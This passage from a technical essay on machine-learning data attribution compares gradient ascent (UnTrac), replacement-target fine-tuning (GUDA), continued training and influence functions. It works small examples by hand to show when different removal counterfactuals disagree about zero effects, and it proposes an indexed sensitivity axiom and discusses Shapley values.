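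One experiment tested whether ascent attributes influence to a dataset merely because it shares the test data's answer format. It used a model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on four small synthetic datasets. Two datasets contained a task similar to the test task, and two contained an irrelevant task. In each pair, one dataset used the test format. Both variants of ascent ranked the similar tasks above the irrelevant ones, as retraining did. The cosine similarity of the gradients, a much simpler score, also separated the similar tasks from the irrelevant ones.

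In a larger experiment, they trained a language model with 125 million parameters on eight text collections, including Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The test sets contained toxic language (ToxiGen), gender-biased sentences (WinoBias) and false answers (TruthfulQA). These are the Pearson correlations with retraining when the collections had equal and unequal sizes:

| Method | ToxiGen, equal | WinoBias, equal | TruthfulQA, equal | ToxiGen, unequal | WinoBias, unequal | TruthfulQA, unequal |
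|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |

Only UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv have positive correlations in every column, and each has the highest value in two of the six. The evidence is thin because there were only eight collections to remove. Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that correlations over eight points can't be statistically significant, so they averaged over subsets of the test data, which makes the result depend less on the choice of test examples but doesn't increase the number of removals. They also chose the method's settings using ToxiGen, which makes good results on ToxiGen somewhat easier to achieve.

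The results depend heavily on the settings. On ToxiGen with equal sizes, UnTrac's correlation was 0.42 with Adam, −0.15 with plain gradient steps, and −0.24 with plain steps plus momentum. Gradient ascent on the same dataset can therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the optimiser, and retrained models were needed to find out which optimiser to trust. UnTrac also needed a fairly high learning rate. Its correlation rose with more passes and then stayed stable, while UnTrac-Inv improved for the first several passes with large batches and then got worse.

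More ascent improved UnTrac's correlations even though it moved the model further from the original, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall size or offset of the scores. If ascent adds 1 to every dataset's score, the correlation doesn't change, but a dataset that should score 0 now scores 1. These results therefore support using UnTrac to look for the most influential datasets, but they provide little evidence about whether its zero scores are correct.

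### Fine-tuning on replacement targets

Relabelling avoids the runaway behaviour of ascent because it gives the model a new target to fit. In the three-number model, replacing the target 3 with 0 takes the prediction to 1, below the retrained 1.5. Replacing it with 2, the finished model's own prediction, gives 5/3. Only a replacement of 1.5 gives the retrained result. In general, the replacement must be the retrained model's prediction for the removed example, because the example then has zero gradient at the retrained optimum and doesn't move it. Finding that target normally requires retraining, which relabelling was meant to avoid.

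Fine-tuning on an arbitrary new label teaches the model something that the retained data did not. According to Isonuma and Titov, Schioppa and colleagues (2023) corrected wrong predictions by finding the training examples that had influenced them, flipping those examples' labels, and fine-tuning for a few steps. This is a sensible way to correct an error, but it differs from removing the example, because a model that never saw a mislabelled husky would not have had extra training on the correct label.

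#### Replacement targets from the retained data

*GUDA*, which scores whole groups of training images, calculates the replacement target from the retained images. It works on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, a diffusion model receives a noisy image $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$ and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ that someone added to the clean image $x_0$. The constants $\bar\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the noise level. When the clean image belongs to the removed group, GUDA replaces the target $\epsilon$ with

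$$\bar\epsilon(x_t)=\sum_r w_r\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r}{\sigma_t},$$

where the sum runs over retained images $x_r$. The fraction is the noise that would have turned $x_r$ into this noisy image, and the weight $w_r$ is proportional to how likely that is. The weighted average is the best prediction at $x_t$ for a model trained only on the retained images, so it plays the same role as 1.5 in the three-number example.

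GUDA takes this idea from ReTrack, an unlearning method. The full ReTrack objective also weights each noisy image by how much more likely it is under the retained data than under the removed data. With that weight, the objective equals the one for retraining without the group, up to a constant. GUDA leaves out the weight, averages over only the ten nearest retained images, and stops after 20 passes.

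GUDA penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retained images, to protect its other abilities. This penalty resembles the first term of the PBRF and, as the paper acknowledges, biases the result towards the finished model. In the three-number model, it amounts to giving both retained examples the target 2. Even if the removed example's target were correctly replaced with 1.5, weighting all three equally would give 1.83.

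The final score is the drop in the evidence lower bound, a computable lower bound on the log-likelihood that the model assigns to a generated image. The reference is the corresponding drop for a model retrained without the group.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a full model and ten models that each lacked one class, then scored each class's influence on 2,048 generated images. GUDA picked the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of the images. DAS, a gradient-based method, reached 71.6%, and similarity in a standard image-embedding space reached 66.2%. Replacing the ReTrack target with the target from ESD, another unlearning method, lowered GUDA's agreement with retraining to 61.9%. On one GPU, GUDA took about two hours, DAS took 35 hours, and retraining took 208 hours.

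The number of passes and the weight on the replacement target also matter:

| Passes (weight 0.03) | Agreement on top class | Weight (20 passes) | Agreement on top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.0% | 0.003 | 52.0% |
| 20 | 72.7% | 0.01 | 70.2% |
| 50 | 71.7% | 0.03 | 72.7% |

Changing the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ made less difference, lowering the agreement to 69.9%. The highest weight in the table worked best, so an even higher one might do better. As with UnTrac, choosing the right settings requires retrained models.

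A second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, fine-tuned on pictures in 60 artistic styles. A replacement target is harder to define here, because a model retrained without a style would never be trained on prompts that describe it. GUDA therefore swaps the style words in the prompt for those of a retained style, usually a similar one, and trains the model to respond to the original prompt as the finished model responds to the altered one. GUDA's most influential style matched the reference's for 45.6% of 320 images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity. Deleting the style words instead of swapping them lowered GUDA's match rate to 40.0%.

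The reference model in this experiment also started from the pretrained Stable Diffusion model, because training one from scratch takes too much compute. Anything the pretrained model had learned about Cubism therefore remains when the Cubist pictures are left out of fine-tuning. An effect of zero would mean that those pictures added nothing, but the generated image could still depend on Cubist art from pretraining.

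GUDA is much better at finding the most influential group than at ranking the others. Its rank correlation with retraining over all groups was only 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on the artistic styles. The paper reasonably focuses on the top of the ranking, because the main practical use is to find the largest contributors. But groups with no effect are further down the ranking, where GUDA's agreement with retraining is weak.

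### Continued training on the remaining data

Continued training doesn't require a replacement target. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei and colleagues develop this method into a reference for people who have the training data and the finished model but can't rerun the training or inspect intermediate checkpoints. Someone who downloads a published model is often in this position.

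Wei and colleagues argue that the question one can answer about a training example depends on whether one has access to the training algorithm. With access, one can ask about the example's *contribution*, meaning how much it added to the model during training. With only the finished model, there is no evident way to return to the original training, so they ask about *sensitivity*, meaning how much the finished model responds when its further training includes the example. This sensitivity is a measured quantity and is unrelated to the sensitivity axioms, which are conditions on attribution scores.

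Let $\theta^f$ be the finished parameters, $\Delta(\mathcal D,\xi)$ the change from further training on dataset $\mathcal D$ with random choices $\xi$, and $g$ the measured output. The proposed reference score is

$$a_i=\mathbb E_\xi\big[g(\theta^f+\Delta(\mathcal D_{-i},\xi))-g(\theta^f+\Delta(\mathcal D,\xi))\big].$$

The method refines continued training by subtracting the effect of further training with the example still present, and by averaging over the order of the data. If the loss is strictly convex and both runs converge, the score equals the effect of retraining, because each dataset then has a single optimum that training reaches from any starting point.

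#### The need for subtraction

Without the subtraction, even a null player can get a non-zero score. Recall the model that predicts $\theta x$, with the training examples $(1,3)$ and $(0,5)$ and a fixed divisor. The second example can't affect $\theta$, so Sensitivity(b) requires its score to be zero. Suppose training stopped early at $\theta=2$, and one further step moves $\theta$ halfway to 3. Taking that step without the second example raises the prediction at $x=1$ from 2 to 2.5. Comparing this with the finished model gives the example a score of 0.5, which breaks the axiom. Taking the step with the example present also raises the prediction to 2.5, so subtracting that run gives a score of zero.

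The two runs must also process the other data in the same order, or a null player can appear to have an effect in any finite number of runs. To keep the order the same, Wei and colleagues leave every batch unchanged and subtract the example's loss, divided by the number of training examples, from the loss on every batch. This roughly cancels the example's weight over one pass. A null player has zero gradient, so runs with the same seed stay identical apart from any nondeterminism in the computation.

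However, for their main results they subtracted the average output over all the leave-one-out runs. Subtracting the full-data run had left the scores for two of their six datasets with a shared offset that varied from one pass to the next, which made comparisons with other methods noisy. With the average subtracted, each score equals the example's effect minus the average effect of the examples tested. In the small model, leaving out $(1,3)$ keeps the prediction at 2, and leaving out the null player gives 2.5, so the average is 2.25. The example $(1,3)$ then gets a score of $-0.25$, and the null player gets $+0.25$, which violates Sensitivity(b). Subtracting the average is a fair way to compare sets of scores, but subtracting the full-data run is better for finding zero effects.

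#### Gradient-based scores and the amount of further training

Wei and colleagues used this reference to test existing attribution methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of film-review phrases labelled by sentiment. They left out one example at a time, 100 from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the other two, and used 100 random seeds per example. They fine-tuned at a tenth of the original learning rate or less, for up to 500 passes on the smallest datasets but only one on the text data. The text experiments alone, which used a BERT network, took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

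The measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which stays the same if all the scores are scaled up or down but can change if a constant is added to them. First-order methods, such as the product of the training and test gradients, agreed best with further training at its start, and their agreement then declined. The agreement of influence functions generally held steady or improved as training went on, but it never reached the first-order methods' peak. For all the methods, agreement was lower on the image and text data than on the tabular data.

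Some of this pattern follows from a short calculation. Suppose the finished model is near a minimum with curvature $H$, and take $k$ further steps of size $\eta$ on the full dataset of $n$ examples. To first order in the example's weight, leaving it out changes the output by

$$\frac1n\nabla g^\top H^{-1}\big[I-(I-\eta H)^k\big]\nabla\ell_i .$$

For $k=1$, this is $\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla g^\top\nabla\ell_i$, which is proportional to the dot product of the gradients. As $k$ grows, the bracket approaches the identity matrix and the expression approaches the influence function. Gradient dot products and influence functions therefore approximate the effects of different amounts of further training. This difference doesn't explain why influence functions never did as well as gradient dot products, so the assumption of constant curvature near a minimum probably fails for these networks.

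Averaging over seeds brought the results of further training closer to all the gradient-based scores, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. The optimiser also mattered. When Wei and colleagues continued training on two of the tabular datasets with Adam instead of plain gradient steps, the agreement between influence functions and further training also peaked and then declined.

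To check that further training measures something useful, they flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they tested and used the scores after one pass to look for the flipped ones. A randomly chosen flipped example scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 99.5% of the time on the text data, but only 76% and 63% of the time on the two tabular datasets.

The same gradient-based scores were almost uncorrelated with the results of retraining from scratch on the two regression datasets where Wei and colleagues checked. The scores matched the results of further training much better, so further training and retraining must rank the examples quite differently on those datasets. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' argument that sensitivity and contribution are separate questions, and it makes further training a poor substitute for retraining for finding out what an example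 contributed.

How much further training to use remains an open question. Wei and colleagues note that too little may have no measurable effect, while after too much, the result may no longer describe the original model. They also report a reviewer's concern that the effect may be hard to measure if the model has already fitted the example closely.

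## Four worked cases in which the counterfactuals disagree

In experiments on neural networks, a real difference between two kinds of removal is hard to distinguish from training noise or a poor approximation. To avoid both problems, the four cases below are constructed with at most two parameters and three examples, so a reader can check every number by hand. In each case, the trained model is at the unique minimum of a convex loss with an invertible Hessian, as the classical derivation of the influence function requires.

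Except in the case with a constant model, the model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, with no intercept, and trains by gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from $\theta=(0,0)$. If several parameter settings fit the data equally well, training reaches the one with the smallest norm. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction* that training with a penalty on large parameters approaches the same solution when the penalty shrinks to zero.

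Every change below is the output after removal minus the output before. For upweighting, the change is $-1/n$ times the derivative, which is the first-order estimate of the effect of deletion.

### A perfectly fitted example

The training data are $A=((1,0),1)$ and $B=((1,1),3)$, each written as an input and a target. Fitting both exactly requires $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2=3$, so $\theta=(1,2)$. The measured output is the prediction at $(0,1)$, which is $\theta_2=2$.

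If we delete $A$ and retrain from zero, the only remaining constraint is $\theta_1+\theta_2=3$, which defines a line of solutions. Retraining reaches the point on that line closest to the origin, $(1.5,1.5)$, so the output falls to 1.5, a change of −0.5. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that when a model has at least as many parameters as examples and the inputs are linearly independent, deleting examples projects the smallest-norm solution onto the space spanned by the remaining inputs. Here, projecting $(1,2)$ onto the direction $(1,1)$ gives $(1.5,1.5)$.

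The operations that start from the finished model all give 0. The finished model already fits $B$ exactly, so a warm start changes nothing. Upweighting, the PBRF and gradient ascent all act through $A$'s gradient, which is zero because the model fits $A$ exactly too.

The operations disagree because there are several optima once $A$ is gone. Cold-start retraining converges to the one nearest the origin, while the other operations stay at the one $A$ helped select. Even the cold-start result depends on the initialisation. If training had started at $(0,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the full data would still give $(1,2)$. Retraining without $A$ would also give $(1,2)$, the point on the line nearest $(0,1)$, so deleting $A$ would have no effect.

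#### Why the deletion formula gives 0/0

For least squares, an earlier section gave an exact formula for the change in a prediction, $x_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}x_ie_i/(1-h_i)$, where $e_i$ is the error on the example and $h_i$ its leverage. Here

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so $A$'s leverage is $(1,0)\,S^{-1}(1,0)^\top=1$. In other words, the model follows $A$'s target wherever it goes.

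The error on $A$ is therefore zero whatever its target is, and $1-h_A$ is also zero, so the formula becomes $-1\times 0/0$. It fails because it requires the inverse of the curvature left after deletion, $S-x_Ax_A^\top$, which has a 1 in every position and so has no inverse.

Defining $0/0$ as 0 gives the warm-start answer but not the cold-start one, and Shen and colleagues note that this convention doesn't make the formula work for models that fit their data exactly. We can find what the ratio should be by adding a small penalty, $\tfrac12(0.01)\|\theta\|^2$, to the summed loss. The error on $A$ becomes 0.0096 and $1-h_A$ becomes 0.0195, so their ratio is 0.49 and the formula gives a change of −0.478. As the penalty shrinks, the ratio approaches 0.5 and the change approaches −0.5. The influence estimate, which leaves out the division by $1-h_A$, is only −0.009 with this penalty and approaches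 zero as the penalty shrinks.

#### Relabelling A

Changing $A$'s target to 0 and keeping $B$ gives $\theta_1=0$ and $\theta_2=3$. This raises the output from 2 to 3, whereas cold-start deletion lowers it. Changing the target to $t$ changes the output by $1-t$, so relabelling matches cold-start deletion only when $t=1.5$, which is the retrained model's prediction for $A$.

Koh and Liang treat modifying an example as a different counterfactual from deleting it. Their formula replaces the example's gradient with the gradient of the modified example minus that of the original. They derive it for a change to the input, but the same calculation works for a change to the target. For $A$, the modified example's gradient is $(1,0)$ and the original's is zero, which gives a parameter change of $(-1,1)$ and an output change of +1. The result is exact here because the curvature in least squares doesn't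 depend on the targets.

Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, explain why the influence function misses this effect. Let $J_i$ be how much the measured prediction changes per unit change in example $i$'s target, and let $r_i$ be the example's residual, its target minus the model's prediction. For squared error and several other common losses, they prove that the derivative of the measured prediction with respect to the example's weight is exactly $J_ir_i$. For $A$, $J_A=-1$ and $r_A=0$, so this derivative is zero even though the measured prediction responds strongly to $A$'s target.

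Geertsema and Geertsema compared the target response with the influence function on small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets with between 2,000 and a million examples. They changed the training targets at random, refitted the networks and compared the actual changes in prediction with those each method predicted. The target response reached an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00, while the influence function's $R^2$ was negative on every dataset. Perfectly fitted examples were only part of the reason, because residuals with different signs also left the influence predictions almost uncorrelated with the true changes. These results count against using influence functions to choose which labels to change, as some earlier work they cite did. They say the results are not evidence against influence functions as a measure of reweighting.

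An influence score of zero for $A$ violates Sensitivity(a) if removal means retraining from zero or relabelling to 0, but not if it means a warm start, the PBRF or gradient ascent.

### A duplicate

With a second copy of $A$, the data are $A$, $A$ and $B$. The model still fits all three examples with $\theta=(1,2)$, and its output at $(0,1)$ is still 2.

Deleting one copy leaves $A$ and $B$, which determine the same parameters, so the change is 0. This time every form of deletion gives this result. Each copy has a leverage of 1/2, so the formula also gives $-\tfrac12\times0/(1-\tfrac12)=0$. Deleting both copies leaves only $B$, and cold-start retraining gives −0.5, as before.

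Relabelling one copy of $A$ to 0 gives a change of +0.5. The model can fit $B$ exactly at any value of $\theta_1$ by adjusting $\theta_2$, so $\theta_1$ becomes 0.5, halfway between the two conflicting targets, and $\theta_2$ becomes 2.5. With $k$ copies of $A$, relabelling one gives $+1/k$, while deleting one gives exactly 0 if $k \ge 2$.

The cause here is redundancy, as with the six photographs of one dog. Deleting one copy loses nothing because the other copy supplies the same information, but relabelling it makes the two copies conflict.

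A copy of $A$ is a zero-effect example but not a null player, because adding it to $B$ alone raises the output from 1.5 to 2. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) propose using the Shapley value instead of leave-one-out. The Shapley value splits the credit between copies. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) criticises this split because it rewards people who merely duplicate someone else's data.

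$B$ has no copy, and deleting it changes $\theta$ to $(1,0)$ and lowers the output from 2 to 0. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) has a similar example with a small neural classifier. Its constructed dataset consists of clusters, only one of which contains a single point. Removing a point from any other cluster leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so only the isolated point has a non-zero leave-one-out value.

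If we also duplicate $B$, each of the four examples has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though together they raise the output from 0 to 2. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same result for a simple model in which a group of examples counts as covered as long as one member remains. If every group has at least two members, every example's value is exactly zero, so ranking by these values orders the examples arbitrarily.

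Training examples can be redundant without being duplicates or even similar. If we replace the second copy of $A$ with $C=((0,1),2)$, any two of $A$, $B$ and $C$ determine $\theta=(1,2)$, so deleting any one of them changes nothing. This is true even of $C$, whose input is the test input. Someone who removes near-copies before computing leave-one-out effects would therefore still find three zeros.

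Deleting both copies of $A$ has no effect under a warm start, upweighting, the PBRF or gradient ascent, because these all start from the finished model, where all the errors are zero. Only cold-start retraining gives −0.5. The methods again disagree because $B$ alone allows several optima.

### A loss that returns to its old value

A constant model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input. Fitted to the targets 0, 0 and 6, it predicts their mean, 2. The measured output is the squared error against a test target of 1, which is $(2-1)^2=1$.

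Deleting the 6 moves the mean from 2 to 0, but the squared error is still $(0-1)^2=1$ because the new mean is as far below the test target as the old one was above it. The change in error is 0 under a cold start or a warm start, since the optimum is unique.

For upweighting, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient on the 6 is $2-6=-4$, so $\theta$ increases at a rate of 4 as the example's weight grows. The squared error has slope $2(2-1)=2$ at $\theta=2$, so the derivative of the output with respect to the weight is $2\times4=8$. The first-order estimate of deletion is $-8/3$, which would take the squared error from 1 to $-5/3$, although a squared error can't be negative.

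The derivative is correct for small changes. If the 6 has weight $w$, the prediction is $6w/(2+w)$. Reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.4 lowers the squared error from 1 to 0, and reducing $w$ further to 0 raises the error back to 1.

The PBRF with damping 1/3 stops partway. Let $d$ be the movement of $\theta$ away from 2. The objective is

$$\tfrac12d^2-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12(d-4)^2+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13d^2,$$

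and its derivative, $d+4/3$, is zero at $d=-4/3$. The prediction is then $2/3$ and the squared error is $1/9$, so the change is $-8/9$. Without damping, the PBRF gives $d=-2$ and agrees with retraining. Any positive damping stops the prediction between 0 and 2, where the squared error is below 1, so the change is always negative.

With gradient ascent and relabelling, the change in squared error also depends on where the prediction ends up. One ascent step of size 0.1 on the 6 moves the prediction to 1.6 and changes the squared error by −0.64. Relabelling the 6 to 0 moves the prediction to 0 and leaves the squared error unchanged. Relabelling it to 3 moves the prediction to 1, which is the test target, and changes the squared error by −1.

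These disagreements arise because the squared error first falls and then rises as the prediction falls from 2 to 0. If we measure the prediction instead, every method gives a nonzero effect, though the sizes differ. Retraining gives −2. The upweighting derivative is 4, so its estimate of the effect of deletion is −4/3. The PBRF also gives −4/3, and the ascent step gives −0.4.

Upweighting and the PBRF match exactly only because the damping happens to be 1/3. Deleting the 6 removes a third of the curvature, which upweighting does not account for, and the damping adds the same amount back.

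The squared error returns to exactly 1 only for a test target of 1, but the disagreement can be worse at a nearby target. With a test target of 1.1, deletion raises the squared error from 0.81 to 1.21, a change of +0.4, while the upweighting estimate is −2.4. The signs are opposite for every test target between 1 and 2. A target of 3 lies outside the range of predictions that deletion passes through, so the squared error is monotone over that range and both methods correctly give an increase. Earlier, Li and colleagues found that a monotone transformation of the loss left the ranking of examples unchanged. A monotone output preserves the distinction between zero and non-zero effects for the same reason.

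Even with retraining as the counterfactual, neither axiom rules out the upweighting estimate of $-8/3$, because deleting the 6 does not change the squared error, but giving it an intermediate weight does.

### A prediction pinned by other data

The last dataset is $P=((1,0),1)$, $Q=((1,1),2)$ and $R=((1,1),4)$. $Q$ and $R$ have the same input but different targets, so the model predicts their mean, 3, at that input. $P$ fixes $\theta_1$ at 1, so $\theta=(1,2)$. The measured output is the prediction at $(1,0)$, which is $\theta_1=1$.

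If $Q$ is deleted, the model must predict 1 at $(1,0)$ and 4 at $(1,1)$, so the new parameters are $(1,3)$. The output is still 1, so the change is 0. The model's prediction at $(1,1)$ has risen by 1, but $\theta_2$ is the only parameter that has changed.

Upweighting gives 0 too. Here

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

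so $Q$ affects only the second parameter, and the output doesn't use it. Relabelling $Q$ to 0, or to anything else, also leaves the output at 1. In Geertsema and Geertsema's terms, $Q$ has a residual of −1 but a target response of zero. For $A$ in the first case, the residual was zero and the target response wasn't. The influence function gives both examples a score of zero, and the score alone doesn't tell us which factor is responsible.

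The prediction on $Q$ is 3 and its target is 2, so $Q$'s gradient is $(1,1)$. One gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ takes the parameters to $(1+\eta,2+\eta)$ and raises the output by $\eta$. The step does not use $P$, which holds $\theta_1$ in place. Each further step raises the output by more than the last, and five steps of size 0.1 raise it by 0.74 in total.

This happens because a single gradient step ignores curvature. It uses a multiple of the identity matrix where upweighting uses the inverse Hessian, so it doesn't account for the fact that changing $\theta_1$ would worsen the fit to $P$.

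Scores based only on the similarity of two inputs have the same defect. Li and colleagues show that one such score, the dot product of two feature vectors, exactly equals the effect of a gradient step that raises the model's output on the training example regardless of its target. The dot product with the test input is 1 for $Q$ and 0 for $A$ from the first case, although relabelling $A$ changed the output by one unit.

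Damping has a milder version of the same effect. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the movements of the two parameters from the finished model. Multiplied by 6, the PBRF objective for deleting $Q$ with damping 1/3 is, up to a constant,

$$2d_1^2+d_2^2+(d_1+d_2)^2-2(d_1+d_2).$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $d_2=2d_1$ and then $5d_1=1$. The parameters move by $(0.2,0.4)$, and the output rises by 0.2. Without damping they would move by $(0,1)$, as under retraining. The penalty on movement is larger for one large change than for two smaller ones, so part of the change goes into $\theta_1$ and slightly worsens the fit to $P$.

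Linearising the PBRF gives the ordinary damped influence score, which is $+0.125$ for $Q$ even though the undamped score is zero.

A damping constant of 1/3 favours showing the disagreement because it produces the largest change in this example. With a damping of 0.001, which Bae and colleagues used for most of their models, the change is only 0.003, and with 0.01 it is 0.03. But the effect of a damping constant depends on its size relative to the curvature. Grosse and colleagues set their damping at a tenth of the average curvature, which in this example would be 0.083 and would raise the output by 0.14.

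Early stopping also makes $Q$ appear to have an effect. If we continue training the finished model on $P$ and $R$, with steps of 0.1 on the sum of their losses, the first step is identical to the ascent step and raises the output by 0.1. The output peaks after eight steps, at 0.29 above its original value. The pull from $P$ then brings it back down, and after 100 steps it is within 0.01 of where it began. The warm-start change is therefore 0 only if training runs to convergence.

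### The verdicts side by side

In this table, 0 means the output doesn't change. Upweighting gives the undamped first-order estimate of the effect of deletion, the PBRF uses a damping of 1/3, and gradient ascent takes one step of size 0.1.

| Removal | Perfect fit: $A$ | Duplicate: one copy of $A$ | Duplicate: both copies of $A$ | Constant model: the 6, squared error | Constant model: the 6, prediction | Pinned prediction: $Q$ |
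|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start LOO | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Warm start, to convergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Upweighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8/3 | −4/3 | 0 |
| PBRF | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8/9 | −4/3 | +0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Relabelling to 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Cause of the disagreement over zero | Several optima | Redundancy | Several optima | Non-monotone output | No disagreement | Missing curvature |

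## Restating the axiom so that it can be tested

An influence score of zero for $A$, the perfectly fitted example, agrees with four of the six removals in the table above and conflicts with the other two, so we have to choose a removal before we can test Sensitivity(a) on that score. We could fix this by specifying the removal in the axiom, or by requiring a zero only for examples that make no difference in any subset of the training data. A third option, borrowed from integrated gradients, is to add up derivatives along a path from a baseline dataset.

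### Writing the counterfactual into the axiom

Li and colleagues define influence relative to a specification with three parts: the behaviour measured, the intervention on the example, and the training process that produces a new model after the intervention. They average over any randomness. A test of whether an influence is zero must also state what that randomness is and how close to zero a result must be to count as zero.

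Let $f$ be the measured output, $R$ the removal counterfactual, $\Xi$ the distribution of the random choices $\xi$, and $\delta$ the tolerance. For each $\xi$, $R$ produces an altered model $R_{-i}(\xi)$ and a reference model $R_0(\xi)$. Under retraining, the reference is a run on all the data. Under the PBRF, it is the finished model. The effect of example $i$ is

$$E_i=\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\Xi}\big[f(R_{-i}(\xi))-f(R_0(\xi))\big].$$

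Let $s_i$ be the method's score, in the same units and with the same sign convention as $E_i$. The indexed axiom then has two parts:

- Indexed Sensitivity(a): if $|E_i|>\delta$, then $|s_i|>\delta$.
- Indexed Sensitivity(b): if $|E_i|\le\delta$, then $|s_i|\le\delta$.

When $\delta=0$, the first part is the original Sensitivity(a) with the baseline specified. The second part is stricter than the original Sensitivity(b) because it covers every example with zero effect, not just null players. When $R$ is leave-one-out retraining, the second part requires an attribution of zero for each of the two copies of $A$.

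As before, an example can't count for or against the method if the confidence interval for its effect crosses $\delta$ or $-\delta$. If a method's scores have no natural units, the tester also has to choose a cut-off for counting a score as zero before looking at the scores.

To apply the test to the worked cases, suppose $R$ is retraining from the origin to convergence, the output is the prediction at $(0,1)$, and the tolerance is 0.1. Deleting $A$ changes the output by −0.5 but the influence score is 0, so the score fails the first part. If $R$ is instead continued training from the finished model, deleting $A$ has no effect and the same score passes. In the case with the pinned prediction, retraining without $Q$ has no effect, but the influence score with a damping of 1/3 is 0.125. That score fails the second part at a tolerance of 0.1 and passes at 0.2, so anyone who sets the tolerance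 after seeing the scores can make the method pass.

Comparing rankings is no substitute for this test, because two scores can rank the examples almost identically and still have different signs for many of them. Li and colleagues compared exact removal with a very small upweighting on their clothing classifier. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.98, but the signs matched for only 78% of the examples.

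Some learning systems need another entry in the index. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners whose later training data depend on what they have already learned, so removing one experience can change the data they collect afterwards. Anyone specifying $R$ for such a learner has to decide whether to keep the later data as recorded or take them from a fresh run.

#### Passing one's own test

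Indexing may look too permissive, since a method's designer can choose whichever counterfactual the method already computes. Li and colleagues showed that even the dot product of two feature vectors, which ignores the training label, equals the effect of a gradient step. If $R$ is that step, the dot product satisfies both parts of the axiom.

The linearised influence score can fail the test even when $R$ is the PBRF, for instance if the output is a squared error at its minimum. But any method that computes its own counterfactual exactly will pass, and its pass shows only that the computation is correct.

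The test can count against a method if someone chooses $f$, $R$, $\Xi$ and $\delta$ to suit a question before choosing the method. If the question is whether $A$ contributed to a model trained from the origin, then retraining is the counterfactual, the influence function fails on $A$, and its designer can't defend it by appealing to the PBRF. I think this is the best of the three repairs. Its drawback is that a method can satisfy only particular versions of the sensitivity axiom, rather than the axiom in general.

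### Requiring zero only for null players

Ghorbani and Zou avoid a single deletion by looking at all subsets. Let $V(S)$ be the measured output of a model trained on the subset $S$. They set three conditions for the value $\phi_i$ of an example: a null player gets zero, two examples that make the same difference to every subset get equal values, and the values for a sum of two measured outputs are the sums of the separate values. From these they arrive at

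$$\phi_i=C\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

With $C=1/n$ this is the Shapley value, and the values sum to $V(\mathcal D)-V(\emptyset)$. It is also the average change in output when example $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time.

For the dataset with two copies of $A$ and one $B$, trained from the origin, any subset without $B$ gives an output of 0. $B$ alone gives 1.5, and $B$ with one or both copies of $A$ gives 2. A copy of $A$ raises the output only if it is added after $B$ and before the other copy. This happens in one of the six orders in which the examples can be added, and it raises the output by 0.5, so each copy's value is $0.5/6=1/12$. $B$ adds 1.5 in the two orders where it comes first and 2 in the other four, so its value is the average, 11/6, and the three values sum to 2.

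Each copy therefore gets a positive value, although deleting either one changes nothing. If the dataset contained only one $A$, its value would be 1/4. When someone else submits a copy, the original supplier's value drops to 1/12, and the copier also gets 1/12.

The null-player condition does not require these non-zero values. Leave-one-out assigns 0 to each copy and 2 to $B$, and it meets all three conditions as written, although Ghorbani and Zou state that it doesn't. It meets them because a null player has no effect when deleted from the full dataset, interchangeable examples have equal deletion effects, and deletion effects add up across outputs. However, leave-one-out values do not in general sum to the right total. With a single $A$ and $B$, they are 0.5 and 2, which sum to 2.5 instead of 2. Even $C=0$, which gives every example zero, meets the three conditions.

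The Shapley value can also be zero for an example that is not a null player. Suppose the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 3 predicts $v_0$ before it has any data. The middle example's Shapley value is then $(2-v_0)/3$. If $v_0=2$, this value is zero because the example's effects in different subsets cancel.

#### The rule for training on a subset

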